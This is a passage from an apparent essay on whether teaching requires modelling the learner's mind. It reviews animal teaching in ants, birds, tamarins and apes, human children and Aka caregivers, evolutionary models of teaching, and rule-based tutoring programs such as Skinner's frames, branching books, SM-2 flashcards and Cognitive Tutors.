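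The effect of slow runs is the best evidence that leaders judge their followers. A run is slow largely because the follower keeps stopping to look around, so its speed partly reflects the follower's behavior. But a leader could respond to the same delay by tracking only its own time and progress. An experimenter could separate these explanations by swapping a slow follower for a fast one halfway through a run, then removing the fast one a little later. A leader that judges its follower should wait longer for the fast ant, whereas one that tracks only its own time and progress should still give up sooner because of the earlier delay.

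Even if leaders judge their followers, they would be judging how well the follower keeps up, which is level 2. A leader would need to remember something of the run's speed while it waits. If that memory is about this particular follower, it would count as a very small learner model, which was not needed to explain the evidence on meerkats.

A leader ant gives up sooner on a follower that has been slow, which saves the leader time but does not help the follower. A meerkat helper, by contrast, may disable a scorpion further for a pup that cannot handle it.

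### Followers that already know the way

A leader that could tell whether another ant knew the route would have little reason to guide one that did. Schultheiss, Raderschall and Narendra (2015), in *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, tested what followers know in the banded sugar ant, *Camponotus consobrinus*, in Canberra. These ants walk about 20 metres from their nest to feed in trees, some alone and some in pairs. The researchers tracked 26 pairs and observed what followers did after losing their leaders, whom they had nearly always removed about halfway.

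Eleven followers searched for a little over four minutes on average and then walked to the trees. Another 11 were still lost when the recording ended. Two went back to the nest, and the last two behaved unusually, one of them by taking another follower's place in a passing pair. The successful ants took direct paths, which suggests that they had been to the trees before. Yet all of these followers had been walking at about half the speed of ants travelling alone.

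Schultheiss and colleagues suggest that a follower may know the tree but not where on it the new food is. This is a better explanation than that the leaders were wasting their time. They cite preliminary evidence that former leaders become followers when the food source changes. If they are right, the follower is still naive about the food's location, and the run could still meet Caro and Hauser's first criterion. A leader would not have to know what the follower knows. It could lead any nestmate willing to follow, and ants that already knew enough could decline.

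The study covered one nest of one species, and rock ants seem to differ. In work on interrupted runs, including *Landmarks and ant search strategies after interrupted tandem running* (Basari, Bruendl and colleagues, 2014), most rock ant leaders went on to the new nest after losing their partner. Most followers searched for a long time and then returned to the old nest. Followers had gained some sense of direction from the part of the run they completed, but few behaved like ants that already knew where they were going.

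### A similar run that teaches nothing

Some termites also travel in tandem. After mates pair up, the female leads the male while they look for a place to start a colony. Neither needs to retrace the route, yet their signals look much like those of ants. The leader gives off a scent, the follower taps, and a leader that loses its follower stops and waits.

In *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors*, Valentini, Mizumoto and colleagues (2020) looked for a difference that shows up only over a whole run. They compared 20 runs of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a close relative of the rock ant, with 37 runs of two termite species. They reduced each path to two sequences, one recording whether the animal turned clockwise or anticlockwise and the other whether it was moving or pausing. Then they calculated how well each animal's behaviour predicted what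 its partner did next.

Their measure is called transfer entropy. Entropy, written H, is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. For a sender X and a receiver Y, the calculation is:

```
transfer entropy from X to Y
    = H(Y's next state, given Y's past)
    - H(Y's next state, given Y's past and X's present state)
```

The transfer entropy from follower to leader is above zero if the leader's next move can be predicted better from the leader's past and the follower's current behavior together than from the leader's past alone.

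| Species | Behaviour | Leader to follower | Follower to leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, *T. rugatulus* | Turning | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Ant, *T. rugatulus* | Pausing | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Termite, *C. formosanus* | Turning | 0.206 | 0.009 |
| Termite, *C. formosanus* | Pausing | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Termite, *R. speratus* | Turning | 0.180 | 0.003 |
| Termite, *R. speratus* | Pausing | 0.023 | 0.006 |

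In all three species, the leader's turns predict the follower's turns better than the reverse. In the termites, the leader is also the better predictor of when its partner will stop and start, but in the ants the follower is. The ant leader's pauses predict almost nothing about the follower's, since the value of 0.006 is barely above the 0.005 that the researchers obtained from surrogate data for comparison. Valentini and colleagues liken the ant follower's taps to the acknowledgements that computers send over a network to confirm that a message has arrived, which keep the sender from sending more than the receiver can handle.

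These figures measure prediction and do not prove that one animal controls the other, though the hair test gives separate evidence that taps start a rock ant leader moving. Together, the results suggest that waiting for a lost partner is not enough to make a run a lesson, since termite leaders wait too. The ants' runs differ mainly because the follower uses the wait to look around and comes back when it has finished. A teacher needs to know much less about a pupil that can control the lesson in this way, and the pace suits the follower even though the leader never works out what that pace should be.

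In *Leadership*, a 2021 experiment on the acorn ant *Temnothorax nylanderi*, how well a run went depended on the leader and not on the follower. The researchers had 12 colonies move nests five times. Before the last move, they removed ants that had often led, ants that had often followed, both, or neither. They then recorded how many runs reached the new nest without breaking up and how long the successful ones took. Good leaders may simply know the route better or be easier to follow, so the result doesn't show that they understand their followers better.

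### A pin in place of the leader

If a leader's rule is so simple, a machine should be able to replace the leader. In *Robotic communication with ants*, Franks, Podesta and colleagues (2022) mounted a pin on a motorised gantry, a frame that could move it across a table. They put two scent glands from a worker of the same colony on the pin's tip. The pin travelled about a millimetre above the floor, roughly as high as a leader's abdomen, so that neither it nor the glands would touch the ground and leave a trail. It led ants one at a time over 30 centimetres to an empty nest, along either a straight or a winding path. For the last centimetre, an experimenter took the pin off the gantry and moved it by hand to lead the ant to the entrance.

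The researchers led 47 ants in this way and carried another 30 to the same site with forceps, then gave each ant half an hour to find its way home. At any given moment, a led ant that was still out was about two and a half times as likely to get home as a carried ant that was still out (hazard ratio 2.45). The odds of getting home within the half-hour were about 3.2 times as high for led ants (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 10.3). The evidence that led ants did better is good, but their true advantage could be very small or very large.

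Two controls tested whether the ants were following scent home instead of remembering the way. For 16 of the led ants, the researchers washed the arena floor before the return trip. These ants did not do significantly worse than ants led along the same straight path without washing, although groups this small could hide a moderate difference. Carried ants also did not do significantly better when the pin had travelled the route beforehand with no ant following it. Led ants therefore probably learned visual landmarks. However, the forceps may have stressed the carried ants and made them wander, in which case handling would explain some of the gap between carried and led ants.

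The robot's program could follow a path, but a person controlled its speed with a joystick, slowing the pin almost to a stop when the ant paused and matching the ant's pace when it moved. The person could see the ant and might have anticipated what it would do. The experiment therefore shows that an ant can learn a route from a moving source of scent, with no live leader, as long as someone makes the source wait, but it does not show that an automatic rule can lead the ant without a person's help.

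The pin experiment also doesn't show how much the waiting contributed. Every led ant had a guide that waited, and no group followed a pin that moved at a constant speed. A better test would compare three pins: one with a touch sensor that moves only while the ant taps it, one that moves at a constant speed, and one that a person controls with a joystick. The hair test suggests that the pin with the sensor would work, because a real leader seems to need little more than taps to keep going.

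### What a follower takes away

Some places have more landmarks to learn than others, and a teacher might be expected to adjust its lesson to match. Basari, Sendova-Franks and colleagues (2025), in *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments*, tested whether leaders and followers respond to this difference. In the landmark-rich setting, rock ants moving to a new nest could see laboratory computers, instruments and uncovered windows. In the landmark-poor setting, white muslin surrounded the arena and blinds covered the windows. The researchers recorded 64 ants during a tandem run and then as they returned alone.

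Tandem runs did not differ significantly between the two settings in how winding or how fast they were. Nearly all the runs contained loops, made up mostly of the follower's movements. There was no sign that leaders lengthened the lesson when there was more to see.

Nine of 15 leaders walked in loops on the way home in the rich setting, but only one of 15 did so in the poor one. Among former followers, 14 of 17 did so in both settings. Looping usually goes with learning, so many leaders may still have been learning the route they had just taught another ant. All the colonies went through the rich setting first, so the order of the trials could have contributed to the difference in the leaders' looping.

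Researchers have disagreed about whether followers learn the route or just where it ends. Sasaki, Danczak and colleagues, in *Route learning during tandem running in the rock ant Temnothorax albipennis*, traced the journeys of marked ants and found that followers learn the particular route from nest to food, but not a route home. Led ants in the robot experiment could still be better at getting home if a follower learns enough about its surroundings to find its way back without memorising a return path. The ants in the 2025 experiment did not retrace their steps either. Even the ant that came closest was on average more than two centimetres from its outward path.

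Acorn ants can pass a route from one ant to the next. Colomer-Vilaplana, Williams and colleagues studied runs to food in *Social learning of navigational routes in tandem running acorn ants (Temnothorax nylanderi)*. Summarising the result, Basari and colleagues report that in 90% of runs, followers that had become leaders took the next ant along the route they had been shown themselves.

A leading ant passes on the route it knows, including any detours, and the follower has to find shortcuts itself. *Individual and social learning in tandem-running recruitment by ants* reports that former followers improved on the path they had learned only if they explored alone before leading others. The work on marked rock ants likewise found that routes improved through an ant's own experience.

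### Telling and teaching

Ellouise Leadbeater, Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka argued in 2006 that the ants do not teach. They accepted that tandem running meets most of Caro and Hauser's criteria, and thought the experiments unusually well controlled. But in their view, the follower learns the location of something useful, much as one person learns from another where to find a good restaurant, and we would normally call that telling. In the same way, a parent who gives a child the answer to a sum without showing how to work it out is telling rather than teaching.

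One proposal is to reserve the word "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, because a skill can solve a problem in many situations and a fact in only one. On this view, the honeybee's waggle dance, which signals the distance and direction of food, is also telling rather than teaching. A cat that gives its young live prey to practise on comes closer to teaching, as would a meerkat that does the same.

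Marc Hauser, who co-wrote the functional definition, had similar doubts. According to *The ants are tiny and usually nest between rocks* (2021), a repost of a 2006 press article, he asked whether the ants had learned a skill or only gained information, and whether leaders might just follow an instinctive rule when tapped.

The definition's wording favours counting the ants as teachers. Its third criterion covers knowledge as well as skill, and *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins (Leontopithecus rosalia)*, a 2018 study, lists tandem-running ants as one of only four non-human species that fully meet the definition. The two later functional definitions quoted in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, one of them Kline's, do not separate facts from skills either. The objection is therefore a proposal to change the definition. As Leadbeater and colleagues recognised,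 the change would be awkward when applied to humans, because a history teacher who tells a class the date of a war would not be teaching at that moment.

The restaurant comparison also overlooks how a tandem run works. The leader ant takes the follower along the route at a pace that lets the follower learn its own landmarks, more like a friend who walks a visitor to the restaurant and stops whenever the visitor wants to look at a street sign. The leader doesn't put the route into words, as a person giving directions does, or into movements, as a dancing bee does. Leadbeater and colleagues anticipated this reply and counted guiding someone to a place as passing on simple information. But guiding gives the pupil practice, which telling does not, and carried ants show that arriving at the right place is not enough to learn the way there.

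The objection is stronger when it concerns how widely the lesson applies. A follower can use its route again and lead others along it, but it has still learned only one route, whereas a meerkat that has learned to handle scorpions can presumably do so wherever it meets one. The ant's knowledge may not last long either. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers left at least six days between trials because earlier work had shown that rock ants can forget a nest move in that time.

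The distinction between telling and teaching matters more than the choice of word when judging the premise that good teaching needs a model of the learner's mind. Natural selection can build a lesson about scorpions into a meerkat helper's behaviour, but it cannot build in the location of today's food. The ants show, as the meerkats could not, that an animal can pass on this kind of information without modelling the learner's mind. However, the leader does not have to find out what its follower misunderstands, because every follower that does not know the route needs to be shown it.

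The case that ants teach would be stronger if being led also made the followers better at learning new routes. To test this, a researcher could have some ants led along several routes, let others explore the same places alone, and then compare how quickly both groups learned their way around a new arena. If the led ants learned faster, they would have gained a skill that applies beyond any one route, which is what Leadbeater and colleagues require of teaching.

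## Whether species that read minds better also teach more

If teaching depends on theory of mind, species that understand other minds best should teach the most, and species without theory of mind should not teach at all. Testing the first prediction requires comparing many species, but a single clear case of teaching by a species without theory of mind would refute the second.

*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the traditional emphasis on theory of mind confuses what teaching does with how a teacher does it, and overlooks the simple rules of thumb that some animals use. Meerkats and ants seem to be counterexamples to the strict claim that teaching requires theory of mind. Whether species that read minds better also teach more depends on what other species do, above all the great apes, which have the best claim to read minds of any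 animal except humans.

### Birds that teach a call

Raihani and Ridley reported in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning* that pied babbler nestlings learn to link a purring call with food, and confirmed it in 2008 by giving some nestlings extra pairings of the two. They also considered other reasons for purring. Adults purr during the feed, and they start about a week before nestlings react to the call. If they purred to speed up feeding by making nestlings beg, they should purr before handing over the food, and most often to the youngest nestlings, which are slowest to respond to an arriving adult. The rate of purring also rises as the nestlings grow, whereas it should stay steady if adults purred to show the rest of the group how much they were helping. Adults that purred a lot gained less weight, reflecting the energy they spent on it.

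The adults purr more and more until the day the young leave the nest, even though the nestlings already beg at the sound by then. If the adults were tracking what the nestlings had yet to learn, they would probably purr less once the nestlings had learned the call. The nestlings' age, a level 1 cue, explains the timing better, although the adults might be giving extra practice before the young need the call outside the nest.

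Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, start teaching before their chicks hatch. According to Cosmos' *Fairy wrens teach their babies to sing before they hatch*, mothers begin calling to their eggs when the eggs are about 10 days old, and the chicks hatch at 14 to 16 days. When the nestlings beg, they repeat a soft trill from their mother's call. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues (2012) swapped eggs between nests to find out whether chicks learn this trill or inherit it. The chicks' begging resembled the call of the foster mother, who had called to them in the egg, not that of the mother who laid them. The trill helps parents avoid feeding the chicks of cuckoos that lay in fairy-wren nests.

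Colombelli-Négrel told Cosmos that the mother starts calling only when the embryo is ready to learn. The mother doesn't have to know that it is ready, because the time since she laid the egg is a good enough guide. Mothers also respond to danger, calling to their eggs more often after Kleindorfer and colleagues (2014) played cuckoo song near their nests. This change doesn't depend on the embryo, so it is at level 0. An embryo in a shell shows its mother almost no behaviour from which she could infer what it knows.

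Females of more than one species call to their eggs. BirdGuides' *Fairywrens learn calls before hatching* reports that all the red-backed fairy-wren females in a later study did so, and most continued for five or six days after hatching.

Neither babblers nor fairy-wrens are known to have passed tests of theory of mind, but researchers have had little reason to test them. The case against the strict prediction therefore rests on the finding that these birds can teach as they do without using theory of mind, not on proof that they lack it.

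### A monkey that may teach

Golden lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil, are a less certain case. Adults give a food-offering call to invite others, usually juveniles, to take food from them. As juveniles grow up, adults also start giving the call where prey is hidden, and leave the juvenile to find it. Fieldworkers have recorded 15 instances.

In *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins (Leontopithecus rosalia)*, Troisi and colleagues tested whether juveniles learn from these calls. They gave five wild groups a box of banana slices. In three of the groups, they played food-offering calls from a hidden speaker while the animals were near the box. Six months later, they brought the box back to all five groups without the calls.

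At first, the four juveniles that heard the calls ate from the box 18.5 times on average, compared with 3 times for the three that did not. Six months later, the averages were about 42 and 21. By the researchers' test, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 18 (P = 0.056). This may overstate the evidence, because the researchers assigned whole groups to hear the calls or not. Five groups can be divided into three and two in only ten ways, so a test comparing groups could not have given a P value below 0.1.

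The calls seem to have drawn juveniles to the box without making them better at getting food out of it. The adults may be calling only to lead the young to food, which would make the learning a by-product. Troisi and colleagues note that what the adults lose by calling still needs to be measured.

Even if tamarins teach, level 1 or 2 can explain why adults change how they use the call as juveniles grow older and more independent. Captive adults gave juveniles unfamiliar foods more often than familiar ones, which may be a sign of something more. The adults might be keeping track of what the young have tried, or the young might behave differently around new food.

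### What apes know about others

The best-known evidence that apes track false beliefs comes from Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016). They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where the apes looked. In one film, a person saw a man in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The person left, and the costumed man ran away. When the person returned to look for him, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where the person wrongly believed he was hiding. The apes had seen him run away, so they could not have looked there because they believed he was still inside.

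The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 2017 that simpler features of the films, such as colours and movements, might have guided the apes' gaze. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked ahead in the same way. Another objection is that an ape could, without attributing any belief, follow the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Kano and colleagues (2019) tested this with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned close up that they could see through it, and others that they could not. Only the second group expected a person behind it to be mistaken about where an object was. This result excludes a rule based only on what the person appears to be facing, but an ape might still track what others can see without representing what they believe.

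Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether bonobos act on a partner's ignorance. A bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups, while a human partner either saw the hiding place or had their view blocked by a barrier. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen. Only three bonobos took part, all with long experience of people, and they could have learned that a partner behind a barrier needs prompting. They also received the treat once the partner found it, so their pointing does not count as teaching under Caro and Hauser's second criterion. But if the result holds up, an ape can notice that someone lacks information and supply it when the ape benefits from doing so.

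### How little apes teach

Apes nevertheless seem to teach rarely. In 2008, Hoppitt and colleagues treated teaching as absent in chimpanzees. The best evidence since then comes from Musgrave and colleagues (2016), who filmed chimpanzees fishing for termites in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. Mothers sometimes gave their fishing probes to their young. A mother that did so then fished and ate less, while the youngster fished more. Some mothers reduced the loss by bringing a spare probe or splitting one lengthwise.

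Musgrave and colleagues concluded that these transfers are teaching. Their evidence is weakest on the third criterion, because the films show that young chimpanzees got more practice, but not whether they later became more skilled than others who received no tools. Two years later, *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins* still listed no primate other than humans among the proven teachers.

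In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues compared chimpanzees at Goualougo, where the young must master several kinds of tool, with those at Gombe in Tanzania, where termite fishing is simpler. Mothers at Goualougo transferred tools more often and were more likely to hand them over actively. The two populations belong to different subspecies, but there is no reason to think that one reads minds much better than the other. The difficulty of the task more likely explains the difference in teaching.

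The comparison across species therefore goes against the prediction but doesn't refute the looser half. Researchers have tested theory of mind mainly in apes and teaching mainly in animals that tolerate observers and raise their young in groups, so few species have good evidence on both. Teaching may also be easier to miss in a forest than in open desert. Humans, who have the most developed theory of mind, also teach far more than any other species.

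### Children and adults as teachers

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) describes the view that human teaching is an instinct centred on reading minds. If this view is right, children's teaching should change as their theory of mind develops. Children usually begin to pass standard false-belief tests at about four.

Strauss, Ziv and Stein (2002) asked young children to teach another child a game. Three-year-olds mostly demonstrated how to play, while five-year-olds explained more in words. Strauss and Ziv later described children of about seven who adapted their teaching to a learner's mistakes. So children can teach by demonstration before they can pass a false-belief test, but they become good at correcting errors only well after they can pass one. Responding to errors requires only level 2 information, so the delay suggests that memory, language or self-control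 also limits young teachers.

Bass and colleagues (2019) found that children with a better theory of mind were better at choosing what evidence to show someone who held a mistaken belief. This fits Kline's suggestion that theory of mind matters most when a teacher wants to change a pupil's understanding, although the two abilities may go together for some other reason.

Adults don't always use their theory of mind when they teach either. According to *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, reasoning about what a learner knows can be highly effective but takes a lot of mental effort, so people may use easier rules of thumb instead. In the paper's first experiment, participants differed clearly in which of these strategies they used.

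### Lessons of a few seconds

Some anthropologists hold that teaching is rare outside societies with schools. In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) tested this claim among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa. They filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each and counted every time someone changed their behaviour to help the infant learn a skill or a piece of knowledge.

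They found 169 such events, grouped into 112 episodes. Episodes lasted 20 seconds on average, but almost half lasted less than three. Caregivers showed infants how to dig for yams and cut with a knife, gave them machetes to try, and moved infants away when they were about to tip over a hot pot. Caregivers explained something in words only six times in ten hours.

Much of this teaching was what the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call natural pedagogy. The teacher uses a signal, such as eye contact, pointing or the infant's name, to show that the information is meant for the infant and applies beyond the present moment. Infants copied the skill immediately after 41% of these events.

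Hewlett and Roulette used a looser definition of teaching than Caro and Hauser, with no requirement that it be costly to the teacher. They did not measure what infants learned in the long run, and they filmed mostly when adults were relaxing in camp, which probably raised the count of teaching events. Because Aka adults have a theory of mind, the films cannot show that they teach without it, but many of the events would require little of it. A caregiver who hands over a digging stick and watches, or who stops an infant from hitting someone, can respond to what the infant is doing without considering what it believes.

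### When teaching pays

A rival account explains which species teach by the costs and benefits of teaching instead of by intelligence. In *The evolution of teaching* (2008), Thornton and Raihani treat teaching as a form of cooperation. Natural selection favours it only when the long-term benefits to the teacher outweigh its costs, and those benefits depend on how easily pupils could learn without help. When the pupil is a relative, the teacher also benefits indirectly, because relatives share genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, costly help can spread if c < br, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related.

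Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each young animal can learn something useful alone, or from an older animal to which it may be related. A gene makes some animals teach. When the gene is still rare, an animal that carries it has a better chance of learning than one that does not, because its relatives are more likely to be teachers. Their equations reduce in this case to:

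```
extra chance of learning = r × i × (T - S)

r = relatedness between the pupil and the older animal
i = share of older animals that have the information
T = chance of learning from an informed animal that teaches
S = chance of learning by copying an informed animal that does not
```

If copying works well, teaching adds little (T − S is small). If the information is very hard to acquire, few animals have anything to teach (i is small). Teaching should therefore spread mainly for skills of moderate difficulty.

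The table uses invented values for the model. Relatedness is 0.5, T is 0.9, and having the information doubles an animal's fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing. Teaching lowers an informed teacher's fitness by 5%, and the brain needed to teach lowers every teacher's fitness by another 0.01, in units of ordinary fitness.

| Skill | Chance of learning alone | S | i | Extra chance of learning | Net effect of the gene on fitness |
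|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.045 | −0.052 |
| Middling | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.108 | +0.050 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.010 | −0.002 |

The model helps explain why apes teach so little. A young chimpanzee spends years feeding beside its mother and learns well by watching, so it can pick up many skills without her help. At Goualougo, where the skill is harder to learn that way, mothers help more. Meerkat pups, by contrast, get little chance to watch, because adults eat scorpions so quickly. In *The evolution of anti-teaching*, Johnstone and Allen suggest another explanation, that selection may favour animals that hide their skills from others in groups that often split up and re-form, as apes' groups do. They based this on a model they were still preparing for publication.

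Hewlett and Roulette think their findings count against models in which teaching is worthwhile only for a few difficult skills, since Aka infants received lessons in things they could easily watch in camp. The shortness of these lessons may resolve the conflict, because even a small benefit can justify a lesson that takes three seconds. In the example above, cutting the time lost to teaching from 5% to 1% changes the effect for the easy skill from −0.052 to +0.018.

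The model can also explain why humans teach so much. Fogarty and colleagues extended it to let knowledge build up over generations. People can then have valuable knowledge that no one could easily discover alone, so there is much more worth teaching. This explanation doesn't depend on humans being good at reading minds, though that skill could also be part of the reason.

In this account, theory of mind could still make a teacher more effective, which would raise T, but it would also require a brain that uses more energy. A simple rule that teaches nearly as well would then have the advantage. This may be true for babblers, whose nestlings all need to learn the same call, but a simple rule would do less well if every pupil needed a different lesson.

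### Csibra's objection

In *Teachers in the wild* (2007), Csibra accepted that the behaviour of some ants, birds and mammals satisfies a strict definition of teaching and can help the young learn. But he argued that this behaviour could not pass cultural knowledge from one individual to another, as human teaching arguably does.

The animal cases mostly support his view. A babbler can teach its young what a purr means, but it cannot teach them about a new kind of food trap, because natural selection has fixed what it teaches. Ants can pass on new routes and fairy-wrens different trills, but ants still teach only routes and fairy-wrens only their call. Humans can teach subjects that did not exist a generation earlier.

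The objection limits what we can learn about schools from these animals, but it does not undermine the evidence that their pupils learn something useful from teachers that need not model their minds. It also does not imply that cultural knowledge requires a teacher with theory of mind. As Hewlett and Roulette point out, Gergely and Csibra's account of natural pedagogy has no such requirement. In that account, learning depends largely on the pupil, who treats a look or a pointing finger as a sign that something worth learning is coming. Csibra and Gergely do concede that pupils learn better when they trust their teachers, and that it therefore helps pupils to read their teachers' intentions.

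## Tutoring programs that follow fixed rules

Researchers had to use experiments to infer the rules that meerkats and ants follow. They have less to infer about a tutoring program, because somebody wrote its rule down. Such programs also teach spelling, algebra and computer programming, the kind of cultural knowledge that Csibra thought animal teaching could not pass on. If they can do so at levels 0 to 2, mind-blind policies can teach more than scorpion handling and routes to food.

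### The same small steps for everyone

In *Teaching Machines* (1958), the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed applying laboratory findings on reward and behaviour, many of them from animals, to schools. He divided a subject into "frames", each with a sentence or two and something for the pupil to fill in. Pupils had to compose their answers rather than choose them from a list. They all took the same steps in the same order, and each step was meant to be small enough that every pupil could always take it.

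Six frames teach a child in the third or fourth grade to spell "manufacture":

1. The pupil reads the word in a sentence about chair factories and copies it.
2. She copies the part that it shares with "factory".
3. She copies the part that it shares with "manual".
4. She fills in a letter that is missing from two places in the word.
5. She does the same with another letter.
6. She writes the whole word to complete the sentence from the first frame.

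Skinner expected even a weak pupil to manage the last frame, because the pupil had just written or completed the word five times. He taught poems in a similar way, removing more letters from each line every time it reappeared. After 20 to 24 frames, the student could produce four lines without help.

Skinner's machine for younger children compared the pupil's answer with a stored one and cleared her answer if the two differed, so she could not move on until she was right. Older students used a machine with a disk of 30 frames. The student wrote her answer on a strip of paper, lifted a lever to uncover the printed answer, and judged for herself whether they matched. If she said they matched, the machine skipped that frame on the next round. She finished when no frames remained.

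Pupils' answers also helped the program's author, because a trial run showed which frames commonly led to mistakes. Skinner found that one or two revisions, based on a few dozen responses, greatly improved the program. A linear program can therefore improve between versions even though it never adapts its explanations to the pupil using it. Skinner gave the author most of the credit. "The machine itself, of course, does not teach," he wrote, since it only puts the student in contact with whoever composed the material. It remains unclear how much the author's knowledge of pupils contributes.

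EdTech Books' *Programmed Instruction* says that publishers soon printed linear programs as books, including one on bridge and several on English grammar. Skinner had warned against workbooks because neighbouring frames are often so alike that one reveals the answer to the next.

### Corrections written in advance

Norman Crowder, a psychologist who used programmed lessons to train US Air Force maintenance crews, thought small steps were not enough. He said in Education Week's *Branched Programming Gives Life to Outmoded Teaching Machines* (1987) that linear programs are based on the assumption that pupils will learn a concept if the author breaks it down far enough. He preferred to test whether the pupil had learned it and do something about it if she had not.

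Crowder's method, called branching, worked on a machine or in a book. Knowledge Jump's *Branching (Intrinsic Programming)* describes the steps in his TutorText books, which first appeared in 1958:

1. A page explains a point and ends with a multiple-choice question. Each answer sends the reader to a different page.
2. The page for the right answer confirms it and continues the lesson.
3. The page for a wrong answer explains the mistake, teaches the point again and sends the reader back to the question.

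A page on adding fractions might list 2/5 as a possible answer to 1/2 + 1/3. A reader who chose it would turn to a page explaining that she must not add the tops and bottoms separately. In Hackaday's *A Tale Of Tutor Texts* (2020), a reader of the series recalls that wrong answers often led to longer detours of several pages.

The author of a branching program has to guess which mistakes students will make. *Computation in Linguistics* gives the example of a lesson in which students make "We went" negative. Students may want to write "We not went" or "We did not went", but the program can correct these only if the author thought to list them. Students also choose from listed answers, so they only have to recognise the right one, which is easier than producing it. A program can let them write their own answers and mark each one only as right or wrong, but then every mistake leads to the same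 correction.

Skinner also objected that plausible wrong answers strengthen the responses the teacher wants to prevent. Each wrong answer in a branching book leads to a page that corrects the mistake the book's author associated with that answer. A reader who guessed 2/5 would get the same page as one who had always added fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators.

### When to show a flashcard again

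A flashcard program usually has nothing to explain. It only decides when to show each card again. Piotr Wozniak wrote a program called SuperMemo in 1987, and Wozniak (1990), in *Application of a computer to improve the results obtained*, sets out the rule that its early versions followed, known as SM-2. Each card has a number called its ease, which starts at 2.5. The pupil sees the question, recalls the answer and grades herself from 0 (a complete blank) to 5 (perfect). In outline, the program then does the following:

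```
first gap      = 1 day
second gap     = 6 days
each later gap = previous gap × ease, rounded up to a whole day

if the grade q is 3, 4 or 5:
    ease = ease + 0.1 - (5 - q) × (0.08 + (5 - q) × 0.02)
    if ease is below 1.3, set it to 1.3
if the grade is 0, 1 or 2:
    start again from the first gap, with the ease unchanged
```

A grade of 4 changes the ease by 0.1 − 1 × (0.08 + 0.02), which is zero. A card that always gets a 4 therefore keeps its ease of 2.5. The intervals between its reviews are 1 day, 6 days, 15 days (6 × 2.5) and 38 days (15 × 2.5 = 37.5, rounded up).

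A grade of 3 means that the pupil remembered with serious difficulty. It changes the ease by 0.1 − 2 × (0.08 + 0.04), or −0.14. Suppose she gives one 3, at the review after the 15-day gap, and 4 every other time:

| Grades | Ease after the 15-day gap | Gaps between reviews, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 every time | 2.50 | 1, 6, 15, 38, 95 |
| One 3, after the 15-day gap | 2.36 | 1, 6, 15, 36, 85 |

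The difference is small at first but grows, because every later gap is a multiple of the one before. At the end of the day's session, the program also repeats any card graded below 4 until the pupil grades it 4 or higher.

Wozniak set the minimum ease at 1.3 after noticing that cards below it came back annoyingly often and were usually badly written. A low ease can therefore result from a fault in the card rather than in the pupil's memory. A later version of the rule, in Brown University's *Mnemonics II*, also lowers the ease after failures, so completely forgetting a new card once lowers its ease from 2.5 to 1.7.

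In his first year with SM-2, Wozniak memorised 10,255 items, mostly English vocabulary, in 41 minutes a day and could recall about 89% of them. These are his own records of his own program, with no comparison group, so they show that a person can learn a lot on this schedule but not that it is better than a simpler one. According to the Brown University slides, growing gaps between reviews are not always better than equal ones.

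### Matching each step to a rule

Problems in many school subjects take several steps to solve. A pupil solving an equation, for example, writes several lines and may make a mistake in any of them. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring programs for such tasks as having two loops. The outer loop chooses a problem, and the inner loop deals with each step of the pupil's solution.

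The Cognitive Tutors, developed at Carnegie Mellon University from the early 1980s, check a pupil's steps against a set of if-then rules. The rules can solve the problem in every way the designers expect pupils to use. Some rules, called "error rules", are deliberately wrong and produce common mistakes.

Aleven (2014), in *Cognitive Tutors*, gives the example of a pupil who has to solve 3(2x − 5) = 9. The general form is a(bx + c) = d, so here a is 3, b is 2, c is −5 and d is 9. Three rules apply:

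| Rule | What it does | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: multiply out | Rewrites the equation as abx + ac = d | 6x − 15 = 9 |
| Correct: divide first | Rewrites the equation as bx + c = d/a | 2x − 5 = 3 |
| Error rule | Rewrites the equation as abx + c = d | 6x − 5 = 9 |

If the pupil writes 6x − 5 = 9, the program finds that only the error rule produces this line. It displays that rule's message, an instruction to multiply c by a as well, which here means multiplying −5 by 3. If she does so, she gets 6x = 24 and x = 4. Without the correction, she would have got x = 7/3.

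An error rule describes pupils in general. Somebody studied pupils' mistakes, noticed that many multiply only the first term in the brackets, and wrote the rule before the present pupil used the program. The program only checks whether her line matches the rule's result, so she gets the same message whether she thinks the 3 applies only to the term beside it, knows better but was careless, or copied the line from a neighbour. The message probably helps a careless pupil most, since she only needs a reminder. A pupil with the mistaken belief learns what to do but not why her method fails.

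DataShop's *Cognitive Tutor Data* describes an even simpler case. A pupil who types 5/2 when the answer is 2/5 may get a message that she has confused the numerator with the denominator. The program only needs to compare two patterns of digits to choose that message.

The designer also decides how many such patterns are worth listing. In one of VanLehn's examples, a pupil has to divide 42.45 by 2.3 and round the result to two decimal places. The correct answer is 18.46. If she enters 18.45, a program with a rule for rounding errors can suggest that she check her rounding, while a program without one only marks the answer wrong.

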